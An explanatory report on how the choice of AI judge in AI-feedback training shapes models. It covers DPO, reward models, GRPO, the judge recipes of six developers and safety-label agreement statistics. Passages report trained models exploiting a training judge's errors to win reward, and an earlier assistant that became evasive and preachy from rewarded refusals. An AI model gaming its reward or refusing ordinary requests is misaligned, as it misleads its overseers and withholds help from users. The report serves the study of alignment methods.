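# How the choice of AI judge affects models trained on AI feedback

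## What does an AI judge do in training, and where is it chosen?

An AI judge is a language model that labels, ranks or scores another language model's responses. An evaluation judge measures a finished model without changing it, for instance by grading its answers on a benchmark. Developers use a training judge's verdicts to make a model more likely to give the responses the judge marks as better and less likely to give those it marks as worse. Researchers call this training AI feedback, or RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a default method in the literature on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

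### From human labels to AI verdicts

AI feedback is modeled on an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses to predict which ones people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human judgments.

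In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, but had a language model produce all 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, guided by sixteen short written principles. They wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, to give outsiders training goals they could read instead of a mass of private labels, and to be able to change the objective without collecting new labels. They also wanted to fix a problem with their earlier assistant, which dodged sensitive questions and, after an objectionable one, could go on dodging for the rest of the conversation. They traced this habit to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so labelers' preferences about refusals could already pass into a model when the labelers were human.

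Two years later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared the two sources of labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one model on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and asked people to rate the results. Raters found 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, 76% from the one trained on human feedback, and 64% from the starting model. On summarization and helpful dialogue, the two methods tied. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

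That price gap has grown. The textbook puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI label at under one cent. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, reported a cost of ¥0.32 for a GPT-3.5 model to compare nine responses to a prompt, against roughly ¥150 for human annotators. But their judge's preferences matched human ones on 78% of open questions and only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, because it tended to score detailed, stylish responses above correct ones.

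### One prompt through the pipeline

In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. One response recommends a made-up app. Another explains that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and advises against it. These could be the two candidates that an AI judge compares. The model in training usually writes both, because developers sample it more than once on the same prompt.

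The judge receives the conversation, two responses marked A and B, and an instruction for choosing between them. One of the sixteen principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". In the original method, software reads the probabilities the judge assigns to the answers "A" and "B" and uses them as the label, and the judge writes no explanation. Newer judges more often write out their reasoning before choosing.

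Almost any judge would label this pair correctly, but closer pairs are harder. Suppose one response refuses in a single line, while the other refuses to help with the break-in but explains how home networks get compromised, so that the user can secure their own. Two competent judges could disagree about whether the second response is more helpful or more dangerous, and so label the pair in opposite ways. The label then enters training by one of three routes.

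The most direct way to train a model on a judge's verdicts is direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer stores each verdict as a preference pair, with one response chosen and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn from such pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model that keeps the new one from drifting too far. Pairs that the model still ranks against the label get more weight. A pair that contradicts the rest of the data therefore gets extra weight whether the case is subtle or the judge made a mistake. DPO has no step that catches such mistakes, so developers filter the pairs before training. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix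 "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small recent example, had a judge compare 382 pairs twice, kept the 307 with consistent verdicts, and used 240 of those directly for DPO.

The second route uses a reward model, as in Constitutional AI. The judge labels a large set of pairs once, and a reward model that learns to imitate those labels does the scoring from then on, so the judge influences training indirectly. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model has seen only responses from an early version of the model being trained, so its scores become less reliable as training changes what that model writes.

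On the third route, the judge itself scores responses during training. Lee and colleagues tried this with scores from 1 to 10. A common algorithm for it today is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the algorithm compares every score with the group's average. If four responses to the wifi prompt get 2, 6, 8 and 8, the average is 6, so training makes the first response less likely, the last two more likely, and leaves the second about as likely as before. Live scoring takes a lot of computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reasoning judges, which write out a chain of thought before scoring, and set aside as many machines for them as for the model they were training.

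In GRPO, switching judges affects the model only if the new judge orders responses to the same prompt differently or puts different gaps between their scores. Taking one point off every response would change nothing, since the average would fall by a point too. If a judge gave all four responses an 8, the model would learn nothing from that prompt. DPO with plain chosen-and-rejected labels uses only the order within each pair. A uniformly harsher judge may therefore produce the same model as a lenient one, unless the developer turns its scores into pass or fail at a fixed threshold.

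Any judge can select only among the candidates it receives. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this limit with a toy problem of 100 possible actions. In it, a weak model trained on a critic's preferences ended up worse than one that imitated a strong teacher, because the weak model's own attempts contained no good answers for the critic to reward.

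### The decisions inside "the judge"

A developer who reports having used a certain model as judge has named one decision out of at least seven.

The first choice is which model to use as the judge. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, keeping the task and prompt the same. Agreement with human preferences on summaries fell from 78.0% for the large model to 73.8% for the small and 62.7% for the extra-small. Size also affected position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the large model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the extra-small model in 56%. In those cases, the large model nearly always favored the first position, while the two smaller models favored the second.

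Developers do not always control which version of a judge they use. Lee and colleagues warned that nobody could reproduce their labels exactly, since Google may change the models it hosts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran its judges under undated model names, which do not identify the version that answered. Companies also withdraw models. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training on written grading criteria, lost access to its evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through and switched to Sonnet 4.6. The paper warns readers not to compare the new scores with the old.

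A judge's agreement with people also depends on its prompt, the text around the responses. When Lee and colleagues added eight worked examples to a detailed prompt, their judge's agreement with human preferences on summaries fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) treats such features as settings to tune, including whether the judge must first answer the question itself and whether it must explain its choice.

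The rubric is the set of written criteria the judge applies. It is usually part of the prompt, but this report treats it separately because it describes what the developer wants. When Bai and colleagues found that their model was becoming preachy and accusatory, they rewrote some principles to discourage such responses, and the behavior seemed to improve.

The answer format determines whether the judge picks a winner, gives a score, or checks criteria one at a time. It affects both quality and training time. For judges that gave no reasoning, Bai and colleagues got much better results from probabilities than from all-or-nothing labels. Liu and colleagues needed about six times as long to train with a judge that compared pairs as with one that scored single responses.

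Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much randomness goes into a judge's verdict. In *LifeSearch* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all three runs on 94.5% of criteria, and setting the temperature to zero raised that share to 98.0%. Researchers can't always choose the temperature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one judge had an enforced temperature of 1 while the others ran at 0, so switching between that judge and another also changed the temperature.

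The last choice is the rule for combining verdicts. Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The developers of the speech model discarded pairs that received different verdicts in the two passes. The two rules produce different datasets from the same verdicts because only averaging keeps the close calls.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied several of these seven decisions, including the choice of model, one at a time across ten recent models. In one task, judges were given the right answer to a hard exam question and decided whether another answer was correct. Changing the model flipped 4.1% of verdicts, changing the level of prompt detail 2.5%, and changing the reasoning effort 2.0%. On the 47 most ambiguous of the 600 items, the figures were 36.5%, 17.5% and 13.5%. Those items counted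 as ambiguous because the judges disagreed on them, which inflates all three figures, but the ranking is still informative. When judges instead rated how toxic a sentence was, the choice of rating scale shifted the average score slightly more than the choice of model did, largely because one scale, which ran from −3 to 3, worked poorly.

### Changing only the model

The question is what changes when only the judge model changes, with the prompts, candidate responses, rubric and training recipe held fixed. The change can affect both the labels and the behavior of the model trained on them. The effect on labels is measured by the flip rate, the share of labels that differ under the new judge. When the judge scores responses live during training, the candidate responses can't be held fixed after the first update, because models trained with different judges begin to write different text. A researcher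 can still fix the starting model and the prompts. *QUBRIC* includes almost exactly this experiment, using three judges in turn and keeping everything else constant. The three trained models performed about equally well on benchmarks that do not measure safety.

The choice of judge is a design decision because a developer can make it deliberately and easily before training begins. It also matters more than the choice of any one human annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that the judge does. Human annotators err in different directions, so much of their error cancels when there are enough of them, but a single judge applies the same leanings to every pair. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data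 is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is the reverse. Collecting more labels from the same judge reduces the noise but not the bias. Written principles do not remove the problem, because someone or something has to interpret them, and in Constitutional AI the judge did so.

Most published evidence on how judges differ concerns evaluation judges, and it bears directly on the flip rate. A judge that labels a response unsafe when grading a benchmark would presumably do the same when labeling training data under the same instructions. The evidence is a much weaker guide to how the trained model will behave. An evaluation judge's mistake makes one measurement wrong, but under reinforcement learning the model can find and exploit a training judge's mistakes, because responses that the judge overrates still earn reward.

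Liu and colleagues compared how judges perform on a fixed test with how they perform in training. They trained several judges to imitate a stronger one, measured how well each agreed with it on the test, and then used them in GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 85.9. Models trained with the larger judge learned to score well with it, but their scores from the stronger judge collapsed. Models trained with the smaller judge kept gaining under the stronger judge too, but with responses that both the smaller and the stronger judge wrongly rated highly. Lee and colleagues had earlier found a milder mismatch. They trained two reward models on labels from differently prompted judges, and the one that predicted human preferences better (77.9% against 74.2%) produced the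 worse summarizer.

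## Which judges do developers use, and what reasons do they give?

Developers who publish their training recipes usually name the judge, but they less often explain why they chose it and rarely train a second model with a different judge for comparison. Six technical reports from five developers, published from 2024 to 2026, show this pattern. Together they cover all three ways of using a judge's verdicts in training: as stored preference pairs, through a reward model, and as live scores.

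### Price, licenses and other reasons

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the oldest recipes and gives the fullest explanation for the choice of judge. Tülu 3 is a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. To make preference pairs, the researchers collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers took the response with the highest average as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They used GPT-4o because it was easy to use, requests cost less, and OpenAI's batch service returned labels quickly. They could choose on these practical grounds because models trained on labels from five candidate judges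 had performed similarly on benchmarks.

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) of the Japanese project LLM-jp build training data only with models under open-source licenses, so that they can release the result freely and outsiders can repeat the work. This rule excludes OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Their judge is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also satisfied the rule, since the team used it to label web pages for an earlier stage of training. In describing the preference data, the team does not explain why it chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

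Skywork AI, which trains reward models for others to use, uses a group of judges because it was worried about bias. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, noticed in their early labels that language models had strong biases that differed from model to model. They list 19 models and tools that labeled pairs at some stage, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Each judge in the group labels a pair several times. The researchers combine each judge's answers before merging the results across judges, to limit the influence of any single model.

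They also showed the judges up to eight similar pairs that people had already labeled. Judges working alone matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and well-matched examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, but the reference labels came from annotators who could consult language models, which probably favors procedures that use a language model. The test compared ways of labeling and did not compare different judges.

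The Indian company Gnani.AI trained its own judge to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*). The team built the judge from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open Google model. Nearly three quarters of the judge's training examples came from pairs of answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, labeled by another Google model, Gemini Flash. The team's goal of handling open-ended requests in Indian languages explains why they wanted such a judge, but not why they used Gemini Flash's preferences to train it. They also do not say which version of Gemini Flash they used.

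Raj and colleagues compared their finished judge with Nvidia's Qwen3-Nemotron-235B, which has about nine times as many parameters. On RM-Bench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two responses, their judge scored 90.8 and Nvidia's scored 87.3. Most of the gap came from hard items, where the response with the better style has the worse substance. The researchers caution that they have not checked their judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages. They used the judge only in an experimental branch and trained the model they released on tasks that programs can check.

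The other two recipes give no reason for their choice of judge. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4o labeled preference pairs for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, but not why Microsoft used GPT-4o or which version it was. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) identifies its live judge in a footnote as Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode turned off. The report says Ai2 tested few options at this stage because reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive to try every dataset and algorithm. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days, later cut to six. Testing a second judge in full would have meant another such run.

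### Judges that know the writing they judge

In most of these recipes, the judge or a closely related model also wrote some of the text involved. Phi-4 is the clearest case. Abdin and colleagues sampled responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, combined them into about 850,000 pairs, and had GPT-4o score both responses in each pair for accuracy, style and detail. GPT-4o was therefore sometimes comparing its own response with one from phi-4, which the researchers describe as its student. If GPT-4o favored its own writing, DPO would have pushed phi-4 toward that style whether or not it was better. The description of this step doesn't mention any check for this bias.

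One result is consistent with that worry but doesn't prove it. The round of training on GPT-4o's labels helped especially on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark that also uses a GPT-4 judge. On its own, the round raised phi-4's ArenaHard score from 56.7 to 69.8, but raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, only from 77.1 to 77.6. Phi-4 may have become better at conversation, or better at writing responses that GPT-4 models rate highly. Matching GPT-4's preferred style can't explain everything, however, because a separate round of DPO, built mainly on questions with checkable answers, raised the ArenaHard score to 66.5 without a judge comparing whole responses.

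Olmo 3 uses Qwen models at every stage. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, generated many of the worked solutions that Olmo 3 first learned to imitate. Qwen3 32B then generated the chosen responses for the reasoning model's preference pairs, and later served as the live judge. Olmo 3 had already learned from a large amount of Qwen-generated text by the time Qwen3 32B scored its responses.

Liu and colleagues at LLM-jp gave gpt-oss-120b an even larger role in training LLM-jp-4. They used it to write most of the answers for the first stage of post-training, then to rate answers on five qualities, and kept only those with full marks on all five. They later used it to judge the trained model's responses for DPO. They evaluated the finished model's conversation and safety with GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. If OpenAI's models share a mistaken preference, that evaluation could miss it.

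Other projects have looser connections between their models. Skywork built its reward models on Qwen and Llama, and its judges included models from both families. More than 99% of its pairs contain text written by language models. Gnani's judge is derived from Google's models, and the model it trained is derived from Nvidia's. Two other, unnamed models wrote the responses for the judge's Indian-language training pairs.

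### Preference pairs without a judge

A developer can also build preference pairs without a judge. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 used Qwen3 32B to write the chosen response to each of 200,000 prompts and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected one. This approach assumes that the larger model usually gives the better answer. Ai2 had used judges for earlier models, but judging works best with responses from a varied pool of models, and few open models with visible reasoning were available at the time.

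In a test on a 7-billion-parameter version, training on the pairs raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, so the improvement came from the contrast between good and bad responses.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), from which Ai2 took the method, compared it with training on Tülu 3's data, which GPT-4o had labelled. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model on pairs written by small models gave a benchmark average 0.4 points higher than training it on Tülu 3's data. The responses differed as well as the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. It does show that, for general skills, a developer can get similar results without paying for a strong model to compare responses.

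Without a judge, the choice of the two models that write the responses determines what counts as better. This could go wrong on safety prompts. Nearly 12,000 of Olmo 3's 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets, and Ai2 labeled them by the same rule, preferring the larger model's response. A larger model is probably better at telling a harmless request from a harmful one that resembles it. But if the small model refused a dangerous request and the large one partly complied, the pair would train Olmo 3 to favor partial compliance, and no judge would correct the label.

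For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning first, Ai2 combined such pairs with others that a GPT model had labeled. The two kinds of data improved the model in complementary ways.

### What the judges are told about safety

Of the six recipes, only LLM-jp-4 describes a separate safety instruction for its judge. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated responses to most prompts for helpfulness from 1 to 10, but rated responses to prompts from one safety dataset for safety from 1 to 5. The team sampled four responses to each prompt and paired the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. It kept a safety pair if the better response scored above 3 and the two scores differed by at least one point.

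Such a narrow gap makes the choice of judge important. If another judge rated the chosen response one point lower, the two responses would tie and the pair would be dropped. A rating two points lower would reverse the preference. However, safety pairs made up only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs (0.8%) used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The other recipes give the judge less guidance on safety. Tülu 3's four ratings do not include harmlessness. Phi-4's preference data included safety prompts, but the criteria that Abdin and colleagues list for GPT-4o are accuracy, style and detail. Taken literally, these criteria give a judge no reason to prefer a refusal over an accurate, detailed guide to hacking a neighbor's wifi. GPT-4o would probably have preferred the refusal anyway, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse such requests. When the instructions leave out safety, the judge's preferences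 about it depend on the judge's own training, and therefore on which judge the developer chooses.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. For the reasoning model, Qwen3 32B judged only the chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, and programs checked the rest. Some of the chat prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, which can include sensitive requests. The judge gave each response a single score for quality. Gnani's judge likewise rates helpfulness. Skywork sorted its prompts into eleven named categories, none of them safety, though its models also wrote a guideline for each pair, which could mention safety.

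### How much the recipes disclose

The table compares the six recipes. "None reported" means that the description of the judge mentions no such test.

| Recipe | Training judge and version | Use | Relation to the trained model and the responses | Reason for the choice | Other judges tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, Ai2, 2024: Lambert and colleagues | GPT-4o, version of August 6, 2024 | Preference pairs | Trained model built on Llama; responses from many models, including the trained one | Ease of use, price, batch speed | Five candidates, each used to train a model |
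| Phi-4, Microsoft, 2024: Abdin and colleagues | GPT-4o, no version | Preference pairs | Judge taught the trained model and wrote some of the responses | None given | None reported |
| Olmo 3, Ai2, 2025: *Olmo 3* | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off; a GPT model for some pairs | Live scores; preference pairs | Qwen models wrote much of the trained model's earlier data | None given for the live judge | None reported for the live judge |
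| Skywork-Reward-V2, Skywork AI, 2025: Liu and colleagues | 19 named models and tools, most proprietary ones undated | Labels for reward models | Some judges share a family with the reward models | Less bias from any single model | Ways of labeling, not single judges |
| LLM-jp-4, LLM-jp, 2026: Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, open weights | Preference pairs | Judge wrote most of the earlier training answers; trained model wrote the responses | Open license, reproducibility | None reported |
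| Evon v3.3, Gnani.AI, 2026: Raj and colleagues | Own judge, from Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Gemini Flash labels | Live comparisons, unreleased branch | Judge from Google's models, trained model from Nvidia's | Explains the need for a judge, not the choice of Google's models | One, on benchmarks only |

All six recipes name or describe their judge. Three identify a fixed version. Tülu 3 gives a date, while Olmo 3's live judge and LLM-jp-4's judge have downloadable weights, which stay fixed. Tülu 3, Skywork-Reward-V2 and LLM-jp-4 each give a reason that bears on which judge to use. Two recipes compare their judge with another, but only Tülu 3 reports training models with the alternatives. It is also the only recipe that meets all four tests. None of the stated reasons concerns how the judge decides what is safe.

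Reports that name a judge can still omit details about how responses were judged. For an earlier stage of phi-4's training, Abdin and colleagues say only that they picked the best of several responses with an "LLM-based evaluation process". A judge's settings can also affect its performance. When Raj and colleagues capped their judge's output at 4,096 tokens, its score on the JudgeBench test fell from 88.3 to 83.7, because it sometimes reached the limit before giving a verdict. Olmo 3's footnote does state its judge's limit, 2,048 tokens.

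The two recipes that relied on GPT-4o alone date from 2024. The later recipes vary. LLM-jp used a judge it could run itself. Ai2 did the same for live scores, but also had a GPT model label some preference pairs. Skywork and Gnani took at least some of their labels from proprietary models. Six recipes are too few to establish a trend.

These reports are also not a random sample. They are detailed public reports that illustrate different uses of a judge, and two come from the same institute. Developers who publish this much are probably more open than most, so the count likely overstates how often developers in general name their judge. It may understate how often they test alternatives, since teams do not report every experiment.

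None of the six recipes comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Nvidia, so the count cannot show whether those companies name the judges they use in safety training. Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper is too old to show which judge Anthropic uses to train Claude today.

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, had released that model's post-training data. In 2026, the LLM-jp team still described the development of many leading models as not fully public. Both observations are about openness in general, not judges in particular, and a company could keep its data private while naming the model that labeled it.

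## How often do AI judges agree about what is safe?

When researchers gave several AI judges the same responses, pairs of judges agreed on anywhere from 36% to more than 90% of safety labels, depending on the judges, the responses and the instructions. Agreement matters because developers choose judges by price and license, which would carry little risk if competent judges nearly always gave the same labels. These studies used judges mainly to evaluate rather than train models, but their results give a first estimate of the flip rate.

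### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of responses to which two judges give the same label. The flip rate is the share they label differently, so judges who agree on 90% of responses have a flip rate of 10%.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because two judges who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time whatever they think of the hard cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

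kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would match if each kept its own proportion of safe and unsafe labels but assigned them at random.

Suppose two judges label the same 100 responses. Each calls 10 unsafe, with 5 in common. They agree on 5 unsafe responses and 85 safe ones, so raw agreement is 90%. By chance, both would say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

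Now suppose each judge calls 50 responses unsafe, and 45 of those are the same. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

Switching judges flips 10 labels in both cases. In the first case, half of the responses that the old judge labeled unsafe lose that label, but in the second only a tenth do. That difference would matter to a developer who wants to train a model to avoid unsafe responses.

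Researchers with more than two judges use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are interpreted the same way. A negative value means the judges agreed less often than expected by chance.

### Violence and financial advice

The same judges can agree well on one subject and hardly at all on another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges 56 English responses to requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects, and 300 responses to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as whether a named person should get a credit card. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A and GPT-4o mini, which had also written all the responses. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether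 it was safe, refused the request and gave enough warnings.

Pairs of judges agreed about safety 92% of the time on the violence set (alpha = 0.60) and 74% of the time on the advice set (alpha = −0.04).

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for most of the drop in raw agreement. It called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The instructions listed advice in regulated domains as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku may have read them more literally than the other judges did. It matched the others on only 45% of safety labels for this set, averaged over English and five translations. Based on the published averages, the other five judges matched one another on about 93%. Their kappa was still close to zero because they called almost everything safe and rarely agreed on the exceptions.

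The judges also disagreed about warnings. Cohere's Command A more readily judged that a response contained enough of them. On the advice set, it matched the other judges 59% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.07. Gemini matched them 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45.

The judges agreed most on questions that a judge can answer by looking for something in the text. On the violence set, alpha was 0.90 for whether the response refused and 0.03 for whether it handled cultural details appropriately.

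### Large judges, small judges and people

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found steadier agreement among five large judges: Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The benchmark tests models that accept text, images, video and sound, using 972 harmful requests that were each converted into 24 formats. For each response, the judges decided whether the tested model had understood the input, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Across the three questions, pairs of judges agreed 89.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.76.

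Harmfulness was the hardest of the three, with 87.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.72. GPT-4o and Claude agreed on it most often (90.7%), and Gemini and DeepSeek agreed least often (85.1%). All five judges gave the same answer on 65.8% of responses, four out of five on 22.6%, and three out of five on the remaining 11.6%. Six of the ten possible pairs of judges agree in a four-to-one vote and four agree in a three-to-two vote, so these vote counts imply an average pairwise agreement of 84%, slightly below the 87.5% figure. Replacing one of these judges with another would therefore flip between 12% and 16% of the harmfulness labels on average.

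People disagree about safety too. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had two judges (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three people score the same 80 texts, which were either final answers or the reasoning that preceded them. Each text got a score from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) on each of 20 safety principles, and scores of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. Kappa between the judges was 0.75 on final answers and 0.72 on reasoning, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 between people. The judges also agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement between judges therefore probably comes from the task and would remain even with better judges.

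The sample is effectively smaller than 1,600 scores per labeler. A judge scored all 20 principles at once, and most principles have little to do with any one text, so many of the scores were probably easy 1s. An answer about weapons, for example, gives no reason for a high score on environmental safety. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found more agreement among people than among judges. Three people who labeled 500 of the study's responses reached a kappa of 0.84 with one another, while the judges reached 0.76 on the full set.

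Agreement was by far the lowest among three smaller judges. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) presents a patch for open models that have lost some of their safety training through later fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B labeled 275,966 responses from patched models, in most cases as either refusing or complying. All three agreed on 22.4% of the responses. Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5%, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, and Qwen and Gemma on 36.2%.

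Differences of opinion are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since two judges labelling by coin toss would agree half the time. Some of the judges' output was probably invalid. When three judges choose between two labels, at least two of them must agree. With 22.4% of votes unanimous, the three pairwise agreement rates should add up to 144.8%, but they add up to 138.7%. This suggests that on about 6% of responses no two judges returned the same label, which can happen only if at least one of them gave an answer other than the two labels. Han and Takahashi also checked a sample of 240 responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and found that 35 had only one usable vote.

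The task was also harder than it sounds because several prompts showed the judge only the response, without the request, and some responses came from very small models and made little sense. The majority label was sometimes plainly odd, as when a response that began by apologizing and declining to help was labeled a successful attack.

Agreement on safety alone was probably lower than the overall figure, because the pool also included general-knowledge questions, for which the judges received the correct answer. In Han and Takahashi's samples, the judges were unanimous on 60% of responses to these questions, compared with 35% of the HarmBench responses, 12% of responses about cyberattacks and 8% of responses to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

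Disagreement on this scale can reverse a result, even when the judges score the same responses. For fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the patch raised the safety score by 12.1 points with Qwen as the only judge, but lowered it by 0.1 points with either Llama or Gemma. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, the patch raised the score by 2.0 points with Llama as the judge and lowered it by 22.0 points with Gemma.

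### How much a judge disagrees with itself

Some labels would change even if the developer kept the same judge and only reworded its instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) provide a baseline for this noise in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, using Llama 3.1 8B, one of Han and Takahashi's three judges. The judge labeled every response three times, with the same rubric worded three ways. It chose from six labels, including compliance, refusal, asking for clarification and offering safe help. Over 2.46 million responses, kappa among the three sets of labels was 0.747.

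That self-agreement is about as high as the kappa between different judges in *Omni-SafetyBench* and *Chain of Risk*. The comparison is loose, since a small model choosing among six labels has more chances to be inconsistent than a large model choosing between two. Even so, it means a kappa of 0.75 between two judges is weak evidence that they apply different standards of safety.

Rewording the response has a similar effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write ten versions of each piece of advice, changing the tone, order or length but not the facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave two versions of the same response the same safety label 85% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 78% of the time. Translation could change a verdict too. One response was a single sentence predicting that a loan applicant's credit score would fall between 700 and 750. Gemini called it safe in English but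 unsafe in Hindi because the prediction came without an explanation or disclaimer, although the English version had neither.

### Rewording the prompt or changing the model

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effects of wording and model on the same benchmark. Six models responded to the 400 requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Half asked the judge to check the response claim by claim, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and the temperature was zero throughout.

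Verdicts from two different prompts agreed with an average kappa of 0.62. Sonnet called 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful with one prompt and 37.5% with another. Across the six models, the gap between the strictest and most lenient prompts averaged 13.4 percentage points. Most of this came from wording alone, since the gap was still 10.8 points among prompts that differed only in wording. The wording changes look trivial. For example, prompts that gave the judge the persona of a "seasoned content safety specialist" led to more verdicts of "harmful" than those that made it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

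Zhang then divided the same 12 prompts among three judges (Sonnet, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5), and average kappa fell to 0.47. The wordings were unchanged, so most of this further drop presumably comes from the change of model. Rewording had the larger effect, because it had already lowered kappa from what should be nearly 1 for an identical prompt at zero temperature.

The rates of harmful verdicts support the same conclusion once prompt wording is held fixed. Sonnet was then the strictest of the three judges, by about 3 points. The overall rates were 14.2% for GLM-5, 8.6% for MiniMax and 7.9% for Sonnet, but GLM-5 had received only the third wording of each prompt. That wording also made Sonnet stricter, raising its average by about 7 points, from 9.7% on the first two wordings to 17.0%. In the first experiment, Sonnet averaged 17.0% on the prompts that later went to GLM-5 and 11.6% on those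 that went to MiniMax, about 3 points above each judge's own rate.

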